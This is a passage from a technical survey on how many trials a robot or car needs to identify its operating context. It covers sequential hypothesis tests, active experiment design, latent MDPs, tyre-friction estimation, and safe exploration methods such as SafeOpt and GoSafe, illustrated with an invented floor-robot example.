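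The figure of 350,000 is also rough. To estimate the true distance, Baumann and Schön treat the recordings as normally distributed and use a formula for the MMD between two normal distributions. As printed, the formula depends on the sum of the two means instead of their difference, so two identical distributions with a non-zero mean would appear to differ. This may matter little for the pole's angular velocity, which should average close to zero while the pole stays up.

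Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative because they must hold for every possible distribution. The designer can instead set a less conservative threshold from the data by permutation. The designer pools the two recordings, splits the pool at random many times, calculates the MMD for each split, and sets the threshold at a value that only 5% of the splits exceed. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) proves that such a threshold limits false alarms even for small samples.

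A very small sample still can't show much. In the braking example, there are only three ways to split the four readings from the unknown floor and dry ground into two pairs. The actual split gives the largest MMD, but a random split would match it a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference. A permutation threshold also doesn't guarantee that a real difference will be detected, and shuffling is valid only if thinning has made the samples nearly independent.

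### Is a chirp stationary?

Solowjow and colleagues assume that the data are *stationary*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when shifted in time. They also assume that the system has settled before the recording begins. Baumann and Schön formally assume stationarity too, but a chirp is designed to change over time. The pendulum moves slowly at the start of the recording and faster later, so the early and late samples come from different distributions.

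To check the spacing, they recorded two trajectories per context and found that the MMD between them stayed low when the spacing exceeded 50 samples. This shows that the experiment is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the samples are independent. Without noise, two runs with the same chirp and starting state would have an MMD of zero at any spacing, however strongly each sample depended on the last.

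A weaker assumption may be enough. If every run uses the same chirp, starting state and sampling times, the tenth sample has the same distribution in every run of a given context, although that distribution differs from the twentieth sample's. Gretton and colleagues' limit on false alarms still holds if the samples within each run are independent, because the changes over time affect both recordings equally. The designer has to control the start carefully, because the MMD may rise if the pole begins at a different angle or the chirp starts late, even when the weight is the same.

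Thinning and pooling also discard the order of the samples, which can hide a difference between floors. Suppose that the floor robot brakes with u = v and that its speed follows the earlier model with a = 1. At each step, it keeps half its speed on a floor with b = 0.5, but on a floor with b = 1.5 it overcorrects and moves at half its speed in the opposite direction. If the random disturbances are the same on both floors, the speeds settle into the same normal distribution. The MMD between single speeds is then zero, and collecting more of them would not help distinguish the floors. Comparing pairs of successive speeds would reveal the difference, because the two speeds in a pair tend to have the same sign on the first floor and opposite signs on the second.

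*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of an output for a given input between two samples. For a robot, the input could be its present state and command, and the output its next state. A chirp is much less of a problem here, because the rule relating them stays the same even though the commands change. The test's guarantees hold for finite samples and do not require independent data, so the designer wouldn't have to discard 49 of every 50 samples.

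The test can also show where two contexts differ. For the two floors above, the expected next speed is the same when the robot is standing still and differs more the faster the robot moves. The designer could use this information to choose which speeds to try in the next experiment.

Massiani and colleagues replace the minimum gap with an assumption that limits how complicated the relation between input and output can be. Without this limit, data at one speed would provide no information about another. The constants that express the limit are usually unknown, and the guaranteed thresholds tend to be too cautious. In practice, they estimate thresholds by resampling the data, which they describe as a heuristic.

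## How many trials are needed

Without noise, the maximum number of trials needed depends only on the size of the system. Eising and colleagues need at most n + m well-chosen inputs for a linear system with n state variables and m inputs. Each step measures the system's response to one combination of state and input, which is a list of n + m numbers. If no combination is a weighted sum of earlier ones, n + m steps determine the response to every possible combination.

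The floor robot's speed model, v(k+1) = a v(k) − b u(k), has one state and one input, so two steps are enough. If the robot first brakes with u = 0.5v, which gives the same result on dry and wet ground, the second command only needs a different ratio of braking to speed. Two steps would still be enough if the difference between the floors were ten times smaller or the designer demanded a much lower error level, but both changes would affect the number of steps needed if there were noise.

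### Turning evidence into a count

Evidence from independent trials adds up. If one trial gives D nats on average for the true context against a rival, where D is the KL divergence, n trials give nD nats. Suppose that the robot considers two contexts equally likely and accepts an error level δ. It can stop once the odds in favour of one context reach (1 − δ)/δ, which takes ln((1 − δ)/δ) nats of evidence. For a small δ this is almost the same as ln(1/δ), so

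number of trials ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ D

For an error level of 1%, the odds must reach 99 to 1, a log-odds of 4.6 nats. Each tenfold cut in the error level adds only 2.3 nats. The difference between the responses matters more because D depends on its square, so halving the difference between two floors quadruples the number of pulses needed.

This rule uses only the average evidence, and individual runs scatter around it. A designer can allow for the scatter by fixing a large enough number of pulses beforehand. With pulses of size 1, the expected readings are 1.0 on dry ground and 0.8 on wet, so the robot would name whichever is closer to its average reading. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For an error level of 1%, the midpoint at 0.9 must lie 2.33 standard deviations from each expected reading:

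0.1 = 2.33 × 0.5/√n

This gives 136 pulses after rounding up.

The alternative is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After every pulse, the robot adds the new log-likelihood ratio to a running total. It names dry ground if the total reaches +4.6, names wet ground if it reaches −4.6, and otherwise brakes again. The average length follows from an identity known as Wald's equation, which Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, uses for the same purpose:

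average total when the test stops = D × average number of trials

On dry ground, the total ends near +4.6 in 99% of runs and near −4.6 in the other 1%, for an average of 4.5. Dividing by 0.08 nats per pulse gives about 56 pulses. The same calculations for all three pairs are:

| Pair of surfaces | Nats per pulse | Fixed count | Sequential test, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and wet | 0.08 | 136 | 56 |
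| Wet and ice | 0.50 | 22 | 9 |
| Dry and ice | 0.98 | 12 | 5 |

### Why stopping early saves so much

A fixed number of pulses has to be large enough for unlucky runs. After 136 pulses, an average run has collected 10.9 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 53,000 to 1, although the designer asked for only 99 to 1. The surplus is needed because the total has a standard deviation of 4.7 nats, and a run that falls 2.33 standard deviations short must still end on the correct side of zero. The sequential test uses extra pulses only on the runs that need them.

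The saving grows as the error level falls. For an error level of one in a million, the fixed count is 565 pulses and the sequential average is 173. With normally distributed noise, the ratio of the fixed count to the sequential average approaches four as the error level falls further.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error probabilities at least as low, whichever of the two contexts is true.

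The drawback of a sequential test is its unpredictable length. About 4% of the robot's tests would take more than 136 pulses, so a designer with a strict time limit must decide what to do when time runs out. The last pulse also usually pushes the total slightly past the boundary. With boundaries at exactly ±4.6, the dry-wet test would average about 59 pulses and be wrong 0.8% of the time. Lehmann points out that this excess stays moderate because it comes from a single observation. In an example with success rates of 5% and 17%, and error levels of 5% and 10%, the fixed test takes 57 observations. The sequential test averages 30 to 31 with approximate boundaries, and tuning the boundaries by trial and error lowers the average to between 26 and 31.

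The proof of optimality covers only the two listed contexts. If the grip were 0.9, halfway between dry and wet, the running total would not drift either way, and the test would take about 132 pulses on average, losing nearly all of the saving. A sequential test can even need more observations on average than a fixed one. In Lehmann's example of distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 60% with an error level of 0.5%, the fixed test takes 160 observations, but the sequential test averages 170 if the true rate is 50%.

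Starting beliefs also affect how many pulses are needed. With the warehouse beliefs (70% dry, 28% wet, 2% ice), the odds of dry against wet start at 2.5 to 1. If the robot stops when one of these two is 99 times as probable as the other, it needs about 46 pulses on dry ground and 66 on wet ground.

### The closest pair sets the bill

With three possible surfaces, the robot collects evidence against both wrong ones at once. On dry ground, it can usually rule out ice after about five pulses, but it needs roughly fifty more to rule out wet ground. On ice, the most similar surface is wet ground, and the whole test takes about nine pulses. The total is therefore close to the number needed to distinguish the true context from the most similar alternative, and making the other contexts easier to recognise would hardly shorten the test.

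Lengthening the list of possible contexts does not by itself add many trials. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) use a stopping rule for M listed linear systems that keeps the total error below δ. The test ends when the log-likelihood of one system exceeds that of every other by ln((M − 1)/δ) nats. For three surfaces and an error level of 1%, this threshold is 5.3 nats, which takes about 66 pulses to reach when dry and wet are the closest pair. For a hundred contexts, the threshold would be 9.2 nats, less than twice as high.

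But a longer list often puts the contexts closer together. If a designer divided the range of grip from 0.3 to 1.0 into a hundred evenly spaced contexts, neighbours would differ by 0.007. Each pulse would then give only 0.0001 nats of evidence against the nearest rival, and the test would take about 92,000 pulses. This is a good reason not to divide a continuous quantity so finely unless neighbouring contexts need different controllers.

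If the same controller is best on dry and wet ground, the robot can stop testing once it has ruled out ice, which takes only about five pulses on dry ground or nine on wet. Larger pulses would also reduce the count, but they would make the experiment riskier.

### Choosing among several experiments

So far the robot has repeated one experiment. Suppose that it can also drive a short distance and listen to its tyres. Wet ground hisses, while dry ground and ice sound the same. The invented figures below give the evidence per trial, and are the same whichever member of the pair is true:

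| Experiment | Dry and wet | Wet and ice | Dry and ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pulse | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Listening | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In 1959 Herman Chernoff proposed a rule for choosing each experiment. At each step, the experimenter finds the context that looks most likely and picks the experiment that best separates it from the alternative hardest to distinguish from it. The choice may be a random mixture of experiments, which can be much more informative than repeating one. If dry ground looks most likely, each braking pulse gives only 0.08 nats of evidence against wet ground, and listening gives none against ice. A mixture of five braking pulses and nine listening runs gives 4.9 nats against each. Braking pulses alone would take 61 trials to provide as much evidence against wet ground.

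The best test depends on which surface is the leading hypothesis. If it is wet ground, listening gives 0.5 nats of evidence against each of dry ground and ice, and adding brake pulses would only weaken the evidence against dry ground. If it is ice, brake pulses are at least as good as listening against either alternative, so the robot should only brake.

Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, explain what the rule achieves. They measure the cost of a procedure as the average number of trials plus L times the probability of a wrong answer, so L is the penalty for an error in units of trials. As L grows, the cost of Chernoff's rule divided by the lowest possible cost approaches one. When context i is true, the main part of that cost is

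ln L ÷ (nats per trial against the nearest rival, under the best mixture for i)

For dry ground and L = 100, this is 4.6 ÷ 0.35, or about 13 trials. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended Chernoff's procedure beyond finite lists.

Chernoff's original proof required every experiment to distinguish every pair of contexts, a condition that listening does not meet. Naghshvar and Javidi require only that each pair have at least one experiment that distinguishes it. Their procedure has two phases. While no context's probability exceeds a threshold set above one half, the experimenter uses a mixture of experiments that separates all pairs as well as possible. Once a context passes the threshold, the experimenter follows Chernoff's rule and stops testing when that context's probability reaches 1 − 1/L.

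### What the asymptotic result leaves out

The guarantee concerns a ratio in the limit, but a test on a robot is usually short. In Naghshvar and Javidi's analysis, the gap between the main term and their procedure's loss can grow as (ln L)^(3/4). For L = 100, ln L is 4.6 and (ln L)^(3/4) is 3.1, which must still be multiplied by a constant that may be large. The gap, which the theory neglects, can therefore be as large as the main term, which it optimizes.

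In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) calls his own approach to choosing experiments "very coarse" for moderate sample sizes, because it gives a leading hypothesis the same weight whether few or many observations support it. Misleading early results can then lead to a series of uninformative experiments. The review describes simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot of two problems: finding the odd coin in a group, and matching three populations to three known averages. In these simulations, a competing rule by Box and Hill, which chooses experiments by an approximation to expected information gain, did better than Chernoff's at error levels of around 5%.

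Yet choosing the experiment with the largest expected information gain one step ahead is not optimal in the limit either, except in special symmetric problems. With only a few contexts and an error level between 1% and 5%, neither theory establishes which rule needs fewer trials. A designer who can simulate the contexts would do better to try both rules and count the trials each one takes.

The limit also leaves out the effect of the number of contexts, because Chernoff holds the list fixed while the error level shrinks. Naghshvar and Javidi add a second lower bound for long lists. With M equally likely contexts, the initial uncertainty is ln M nats, and no experiment can reduce it by more per trial than its largest possible information gain. For three floors, ln M is 1.1, so this bound matters little. For a thousand contexts, ln M is 6.9, which is more than the 4.6 nats for an error level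 of 1%. If the penalty L is smaller than ln M divided by the largest gain per trial, the best policy for a sufficiently long list is to guess without testing.

Another problem arises when the contexts form a continuous range. If the designer wants to know whether grip is above or below 0.9, values just above and just below the limit are almost indistinguishable, and the divergence between them falls to zero as they approach it. Chernoff describes a remedy in which the experimenter sets an *indifference zone* around the limit, where either answer is acceptable. For a robot, this could be a range of grip in which both controllers are safe and perform about equally well.

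### When the contexts must be learned

All of these counts assume that the designer knows how probable each reading is in each context. Without those likelihoods, the designer may need far more data. Baumann and Schön's guarantee for one pair of pendulum weights required 350,000 samples, even though they had a labelled recording for each weight. The problem is harder when a learner has no labels and must work out the effects of each context without knowing which one it is in.

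Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, studied this problem for *latent Markov decision processes*, a form of Hallak and colleagues' model with M contexts, S states and A actions. Chance picks a context at the start of each episode, and the learner never finds out which. In the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the best possible reward takes at least a constant times

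(SA/M)^M ÷ ε²

episodes. With 10 states and 4 actions, the first factor is about 2,400 for three contexts and 88,000 for six.

The example behind this bound works like a combination lock. One sequence of M actions earns a reward in one of the contexts, and every other sequence of that length earns nothing. Without the context labels, a nearly correct sequence looks the same as a completely wrong one, so the learner has to search through the combinations even when transitions are deterministic. The bound grows exponentially with the number of contexts but not with the length of an episode, so learning with three contexts takes many trials but is still feasible.

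Labelling the context removes the difficulty, even if the label arrives only at the end of each episode. With such labels, Kwon and colleagues' algorithm has a total regret of order HS√(MAT), ignoring logarithms, where H is the length of an episode and T is the total number of actions taken. This bound requires no assumption about how different the contexts are. For a robot, it may be enough for a technician to record the floor type after every training run.

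Without labels, the learner can infer the context from the episode itself if the contexts are sufficiently separated. Kwon and colleagues assume that, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward differ between any two contexts by at least g, summed over all outcomes. An episode of length proportional to 1/g⁴, times logarithmic factors, is then enough to identify the context almost certainly. The regret has the same order as with labels, and the exponential bound no longer applies.

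The assumption is strict because it requires a gap for every state and action. On the floor robot, a braking pulse of size 1 produces a gap of 0.32 between dry and wet ground, but a pulse of size 0 produces no gap, so the assumption fails if the robot may choose not to brake. Earlier work required a gap for only some states and actions, but needed much longer episodes so that the learner could visit them all.

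The proof also assumes that the algorithm starts with a fairly accurate model of every context. In simulations with seven contexts, the algorithm did as well as it did with labels when it started from a good model, but it settled on an inferior policy when it started from a poor one. Kwon and colleagues can build the first model from unlabelled data under further assumptions, chiefly that short sequences of actions reveal enough about the context and that exploration reaches every state. Even for three contexts, seven states and two actions, they used a million short episodes and 5,000 longer ones, and the method failed when the gap was below 0.2. Collecting a few labelled recordings on a real machine would usually take much less work.

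*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first sample-efficient algorithm for these processes that needs neither the separation assumption nor any other extra structural assumption. The algorithm relies on a new way to judge how well data from one policy can predict the performance of another. The 2021 lower bound applies to every algorithm, so this one cannot avoid exponential growth in M. The progress is therefore limited to short lists, where the exponent is small.

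### Identifying the context on the job

If the designer already has a model of every context, the machine can also work and identify the context at the same time. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that never resets the machine and allows nonlinear models. It has four steps:

1. Score each model by its accumulated squared error in predicting the next state.
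2. At regular intervals, draw a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its score.
3. Apply the controller designed for that model until the next draw.
4. Add random noise to the commands, with a variance that shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps so far.

Over T steps, the regret is at most a constant plus a multiple of

d × (ln T + ln M) ÷ Δ

where d is the number of inputs, M is the number of models, and Δ measures how strongly the added noise separates the true model from its rivals. Earlier methods that switch between controllers had a regret that grew with M^(1/3) or faster. In a simulation with as many as 10,000 models, choosing among them was less work than calculating the controller.

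A separate identification experiment leads to a similar formula. Suppose that each test pulse costs one unit, and that the wrong controller loses one unit at every later step. The expected cost is then

ln(1/δ)/D + δT

which is lowest at δ = 1/(DT). For dry and wet ground and a run of 10,000 steps, the best error level is about 1 in 800, and the test takes about 84 pulses. The total expected cost is 96 units, compared with 157 for an error level of 1%. Like the regret of the online method, the cost grows with the logarithm of the run length and inversely with the separation. It also gives the designer a way to choose δ instead of adopting a customary value.

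Muehlebach and colleagues' method runs controllers for the wrong models on the real machine, especially early on. Under further conditions it can limit the average squared size of the state, but it does not enforce constraints such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. The method is therefore suitable only where a wrong controller would perform badly for a while without causing a crash.

In their analysis, the regret bound grows with ln T when the designer has a short list of models, but with √(dTp) when the designer knows only that the model has p adjustable parameters. Over 10,000 steps, ln T is about 9 and √T is 100. The short list loses this advantage when its models are very close together, because Δ becomes tiny and the logarithmic bound becomes useless. The learner then does better to treat models as equivalent if it cannot tell them apart within the run.

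### How much a designed input can gain

A well-chosen input raises the evidence per trial, but there is a limit to the benefit. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues calculated it for linear systems that start at rest, with a finite list of known models that includes the true one. They assume that the experimenter measures the whole state, that the noise is normally distributed with a known covariance, and that the average power of the input is limited. For any input and any reliable method of analysis, the expected evidence against the nearest rival must reach at least

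ln(1/(2.4δ)) nats

For an error level of 1% this is 3.7 nats, or at least 47 pulses of size 1 for dry and wet ground.

Input design can only change how quickly this evidence arrives. For two models, the evidence from an input sequence U is proportional to UᵀWU, where the matrix W describes how each part of the sequence affects the difference between their predictions. The best input puts all its power into the direction with the largest eigenvalue of W. Random noise with equal power in every direction achieves only the average eigenvalue. The largest possible gain from design is therefore

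largest eigenvalue of W ÷ average eigenvalue of W

Noise in the system also moves the state and provides some evidence whatever the input, so the actual saving in trials can be smaller.

In the simple braking model, each reading depends only on the latest pulse, and all the eigenvalues are equal. The ratio is therefore one, and all pulse sequences with the same total energy are equally informative. For example, one pulse of size 2 gives as much evidence as four of size 1.

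When a system has memory, the choice of input can affect how much evidence an experiment gives. Suppose that a vehicle keeps a fraction a of its speed at each step, and that the contexts differ only in a. In a long experiment, a steady push can give up to (1 + a)/(1 − a) times as much evidence as random pushes of the same power, which is 3 times as much for a = 0.5 and 19 times for a = 0.9. A designed input can have a similar advantage when the system has several inputs. In one of Chatzikiriakos and colleagues' examples, only one of d + 1 inputs affects the part of the system that is in doubt. Random noise puts most of its power into the others, so a designed input gains a factor of d + 1.

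In their simulations, designed inputs identified the true model much faster than random noise when the four candidate models differed only in a few specific entries. When the rivals were 20 random variations of the true system, the advantage was much smaller, because almost any input revealed some difference.

The best input depends on the true system, which the experimenter does not yet know. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore draw a likely model from the list, design the next input as if that model were true, and repeat after each block of data, much as in Chernoff's rule. In the simulations, this worked about as well as designing each block knowing the true system. They prove that the number of blocks matches the lower bound up to a constant factor as δ approaches zero, although the match is looser for unstable systems. The optimization can be difficult when the list is long. Since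 the designer already has the models, it makes sense to calculate the eigenvalues first and use plain random noise if they are nearly equal.

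## Keeping the experiment itself safe

Doubling the size of a brake pulse cuts the number of trials to a quarter, but also makes the robot more likely to skid. This conflict is common because contexts often differ most in where the machine fails. Light braking gives much the same result on a good floor and a bad one, while hard braking reveals the difference at once because the robot slides on ice.

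### Tyres and the limit of grip

Car engineers have worked on this problem for decades. They want to know the road's *friction coefficient*, the largest horizontal force a tyre can transmit divided by the load it carries. But a car can estimate only the force at its present *slip*, the difference between the speeds of the tyre's surface and the car, as a fraction of the car's speed. As slip grows, the force rises steeply, peaks, then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Slip-Ratio Control for Peak Tire–Road Friction Estimation Using Automated Vehicles* that normal driving mostly stays below 5% slip, short of the peak.

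Prokes, Albinsson and Laine (2016), in *Quantification of Excitation Required for Accurate Friction Estimation*, calculated how much of the available grip a car must use to estimate the friction coefficient within a given error. With a simple tyre model, the share ranged from 54% to 94%, depending on the tyre and the road. Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues found a figure of about 60% in *Design of Tyre Force Excitation for Tyre-Road Friction Estimation*. More recent work has not removed the need to use much of the grip. In simulations for *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025), a tyre model fitted to data with up to 2% slip badly overestimated the peak, while one fitted to data with up to 8% slip captured it. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, still calls friction "weakly observable"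 until the tyre reaches its peak force.

A car cannot safely aim for 60% of the available grip without knowing how much grip there is. Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues (2023) used a friction coefficient of 1 for dry asphalt and 0.4 for snow in their simulations for *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation*. With those values, a force equal to 60% of the dry limit is 1.5 times the limit on snow.

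They used a much gentler probe. In an electric car with a motor on each axle, they shifted a small force back and forth between the axles every eight seconds while keeping the total constant. On dry asphalt and a snow-covered frozen lake, this was enough to detect a change in *slip slope*, the rate at which force rises with slip. The probe added less than 0.05 to the ratio of force to load, and a skilled co-driver noticed no change in the car's behaviour on a straight road. But the slope does not directly determine the maximum grip, and it also depends on tyre pressure and temperature. A sudden drop indicates that the road has become more slippery, but not how hard the car can brake.

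Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, aim to estimate the maximum friction because an emergency braking system needs this value before an emergency. In their simulation of ordinary driving, the estimate of the current friction soon became accurate, but the maximum remained uncertain however long the car drove. They therefore added torques to individual wheels while preserving the acceleration the driver asked for. Their controller adds these torques only when it predicts that they will provide useful information, and it takes into account the available tyre force and the car's stability.

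Liang and colleagues deliberately produce high slip, using automated vehicles on trips without cargo. Their controller chooses accelerations that should reduce the error of the friction estimate, but only if the vehicle would still avoid a collision if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. It also limits how hard the car behind has to brake. Simulations in which the car ahead braked this hard ended without a collision, and repeated runs on a real road gave consistent friction estimates.

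However, their field test took place on dry concrete, and the safety calculation assumes that the vehicle achieves whatever deceleration the controller plans, within fixed limits, which it might not do on ice. The calculation protects against the worst behaviour of other drivers, but it doesn't account for the worst road conditions, even though road conditions are what the test is supposed to reveal.

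Sharing results can also reduce the risk. Ojala's method finds moments of high slip in recorded drives and uses them to map friction along the route. If connected cars shared such maps, one car could brake hard to measure friction and others might not need to repeat the test. Ojala has demonstrated the mapping only in simulation, and an old map is little use if the road has since frozen.

### Three standards of safety

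A probe can be "safe" in at least three senses. Let g(u, c) be the smallest safety margin during probe u in context c, so a negative value means a violation.

- A probe is *worst-case safe* if g(u, c) ≥ 0 for every context on the list.
- It is *probably safe* if the contexts in which it would break a constraint have a total probability of at most δprobe under the current belief.
- A series of probes is *safe on average* if its expected total harm, summed over all trials, stays within a fixed budget.

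If random disturbances can also cause violations, the first two definitions need a further allowance for them.

Suppose that a pulse of size 2 always makes the floor robot skid on ice but never on dry or wet ground, and that a pulse of size 1 causes only wear on any surface. Each skid does 8 units of harm, and each pulse of either size does 0.01 units through wear. The designer accepts a 5% chance of a violation and a total expected harm of 1 unit. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

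| Plan | Worst-case safe | Probably safe | Expected harm | Safe on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pulse of size 2, 2% chance of ice | No | Yes | 0.17 | Yes |
| 14 pulses of size 2, 2% chance of ice | No | Yes | 2.38 | No |
| 1 pulse of size 2, 10% chance of ice | No | No | 0.81 | Yes |
| 136 pulses of size 1, any belief | Yes | Yes | 1.36 | No |

Fourteen strong pulses are no more likely to include a violation than one, because the floor is the same throughout and has a 2% chance of being icy. But if it is icy, the robot skids on all fourteen, so the expected harm grows with the number of pulses. A robot that updated its belief after each pulse and stopped once it recognised ice would need only about four strong pulses, which lowers the expected harm of the second plan to about 0.8.

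How safe an experiment must be depends on the consequences of failure. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tasks in which any violation is unacceptable, such as adjusting a medical treatment, from those in which a crash only spoils one run. In the second kind, accepting a few crashes may allow bolder exploration and lead to a better controller.

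The probable standard also depends on where the belief came from. If the 2% for ice is a guess and the warehouse turns out to have a cold store, the strong pulse is much riskier than calculated. For a context that could cause serious harm, it seems wiser to require worst-case safety until the robot has evidence from its own trials.

### Many gentle pulses or a few strong ones

The choice of pulse size depends on how quickly the harm grows. For two floors whose grip differs by d, with noise of standard deviation s, the number of pulses of size u needed to collect E nats is on average

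n = 2s²E ÷ (d²u²)

Now suppose that the harm from one pulse is k u^m, where k sets the scale and m describes how steeply harm increases. The total expected harm is

n × k u^m = (2s²Ek ÷ d²) × u^(m − 2)

Everything in the bracket is fixed, so the pulse size matters only through u^(m − 2). Many gentle pulses are safer than a few strong ones only if m is greater than 2. If m equals 2, the pulse size makes no difference, and if m is less than 2, a few strong pulses do less harm.

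Separating dry from wet ground with an error level of 1% takes about 56 pulses of size 1 or 14 of size 2. With k = 0.01, the total harm is:

| Harm per pulse | 56 pulses of size 1 | 14 pulses of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to u (m = 1) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Proportional to u² (m = 2) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Proportional to u³ (m = 3) | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Proportional to u⁴ (m = 4) | 0.56 | 2.24 |

Brake wear might grow roughly in proportion to the force, while the heat in an electric motor grows with the square of the current. The probability of a skid jumps from almost zero to almost one at some pulse size, rather than following a power law. In that case, the best choice is usually the largest pulse that stays clear of that limit.

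Each trial may also have a fixed cost k0, such as the time it takes, which counts against very small pulses. When m is greater than 2, adding this cost to k u^m gives a best pulse size of

u = (2k0 ÷ ((m − 2)k))^(1/m)

With m = 4, k = 0.01 and k0 = 0.16, for example, the best pulse has size 2.

The rule changes if the contexts respond almost identically to small inputs. In the *brush model*, which treats a tyre's tread as a row of elastic bristles, the force at very small slip depends only on the bristles' stiffness. The friction coefficient first appears in a term proportional to the square of the slip. If the tyre's stiffness is known, the evidence each trial provides for telling two roads apart therefore grows as the fourth power of slip, and gentle trials are safer only if m exceeds 4. Changes in tyre pressure and temperature also affect every trial in the same direction, so repeating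 a gentle test does not average them out.

### Increasing the pulse in stages

A robot can begin with pulses that are safe on every floor. Once these have ruled out the floor on which a stronger pulse would be dangerous, it can increase the pulse size.

Suppose the floor is wet. Each pulse of size 1 gives 0.5 nats of evidence against ice, so the robot rules out ice after about 9 pulses. It can then use pulses of size 2, which each give 0.32 nats of evidence for telling wet ground from dry, compared with 0.08 for size 1. It needs about 14 of these, so the whole test takes about 23 pulses, compared with 56 if the robot never increases the size. Keeping the evidence about wet and dry ground from the first 9 pulses would save about two more.

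If the floor is ice, the robot usually recognises it during the gentle stage and never sends a strong pulse.

The robot can make a mistake in either stage, so if each has an error level of 1%, the total error can be almost 2%. To keep the total below 1%, the designer can allow 0.5% in each stage. The test on wet ground then takes about 27 pulses, still less than half of 56.

Wrongly ruling out ice is the worse mistake, because it leads to a strong pulse on ice, while confusing dry with wet ground leads only to a less suitable controller. The designer could therefore allow an error of 0.1% for ice and 0.9% for the second stage. This takes about 28 pulses, so about one extra pulse reduces the risk of a skid to a fifth.

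After the gentle stage, the strong pulse is probably safe but not worst-case safe, because ice remains possible. A designer who insists on worst-case safety can never increase the pulse based on noisy data and must accept the longer test. If the noise is strictly bounded, however, a reading can rule out ice completely, and the strong pulse then meets both standards.

A car could follow the same plan. The first stage would be the gentle excitation used by Fichtinger and colleagues, and a drop in slip slope would be a reason not to go further. They suggest adapting the amplitude to the driving conditions, for example by raising it from 250 to 1,000 newtons on a straight road at constant speed. They kept the first tests gentle because a car on an unknown road has little room for error.

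### Widening a known safe set

Staging uses a list of contexts with known responses. If the designer does not know how the safety margin depends on the input, the robot has to learn the margin without exceeding it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe and works outward to nearby ones.

It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how quickly the function can change. As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, each round has four steps:

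1. Fit the Gaussian process to all measurements so far, and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the function at every setting.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if it is close enough to a setting already there. The lower bound at the old setting, minus L times the distance, must still meet the safety threshold.
3. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow.
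4. Try the most uncertain of these settings on the machine.

For the floor robot, the setting could be the pulse size on one floor. Suppose a pulse of size 1 has a safety margin of at least 0.5, and the margin falls by at most 1 for each unit increase in pulse size. Then every pulse up to 1.5 is safe. If the robot tries 1.5 and finds a margin of at least 0.3, it can go up to 1.8. The steps become smaller as the robot approaches the limit.

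Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to several constraints, so a setting enters the safe set only if it satisfies all of them. They prove that, with a chosen probability, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. They also show that after a finite number of trials, either the safe set grows or the largest uncertainty among the useful settings falls below a chosen level.

SafeOpt cannot reach safe controller settings that are separated from its starting point by unsafe ones. If gentle and very firm control are both safe but everything in between makes the machine unstable, a search that begins with gentle control will never reach very firm control. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can reach such settings because it monitors the machine during each run and, if the machine gets into danger, switches to a *backup controller* already known to recover from nearby states.

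GoSafe first explores controller settings from the normal starting state, as SafeOpt does. It then varies the starting state as well, to learn the states from which each controller can keep the machine safe. It tries settings outside the known safe region only after these two stages, with the backup ready to take over. If one of these runs reveals a new safe region, the method returns to the earlier stages to explore it. Baumann and colleagues prove that the search finds the best safe controller with high probability, under assumptions that include limits on how quickly the functions change. They tested the method on a Furuta pendulum.

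A backup is well suited to a probe because a robot that starts to slide can release the brake before the test ends. But the backup has to act while recovery is still possible. From a speed of 2 on ice, stopping with gentle braking (u = 1) takes 6.7 units of distance, so the robot should try a harder pulse only where it would still have that much room after abandoning the pulse. The backup also has to work in the robot's actual context, since a recovery manoeuvre learned on dry ground may not work on ice.

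### The smoothness bound

These guarantees depend on a number that the designer usually doesn't know. The Gaussian process gives an uncertainty σ(a) at each setting a, and SafeOpt multiplies it by a factor β to obtain bounds that should hold everywhere at once. In the versions with a valid proof,

β = B + a term for measurement noise

where B is an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*. This norm is taken in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions that the designer chooses along with the model, and it is larger for functions that vary more. If B is too small, the bounds may be too narrow and SafeOpt may try an unsafe setting. If B is too large, the safe set may hardly grow.

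Fiedler and colleagues object that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced β with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant value of 2 in an early version, and Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe. Such values have worked in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the bounds on 100 randomly generated functions with a known norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and calculated the bounds with β = 2. On average, the true function fell outside the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though the number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function, and 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe trial.

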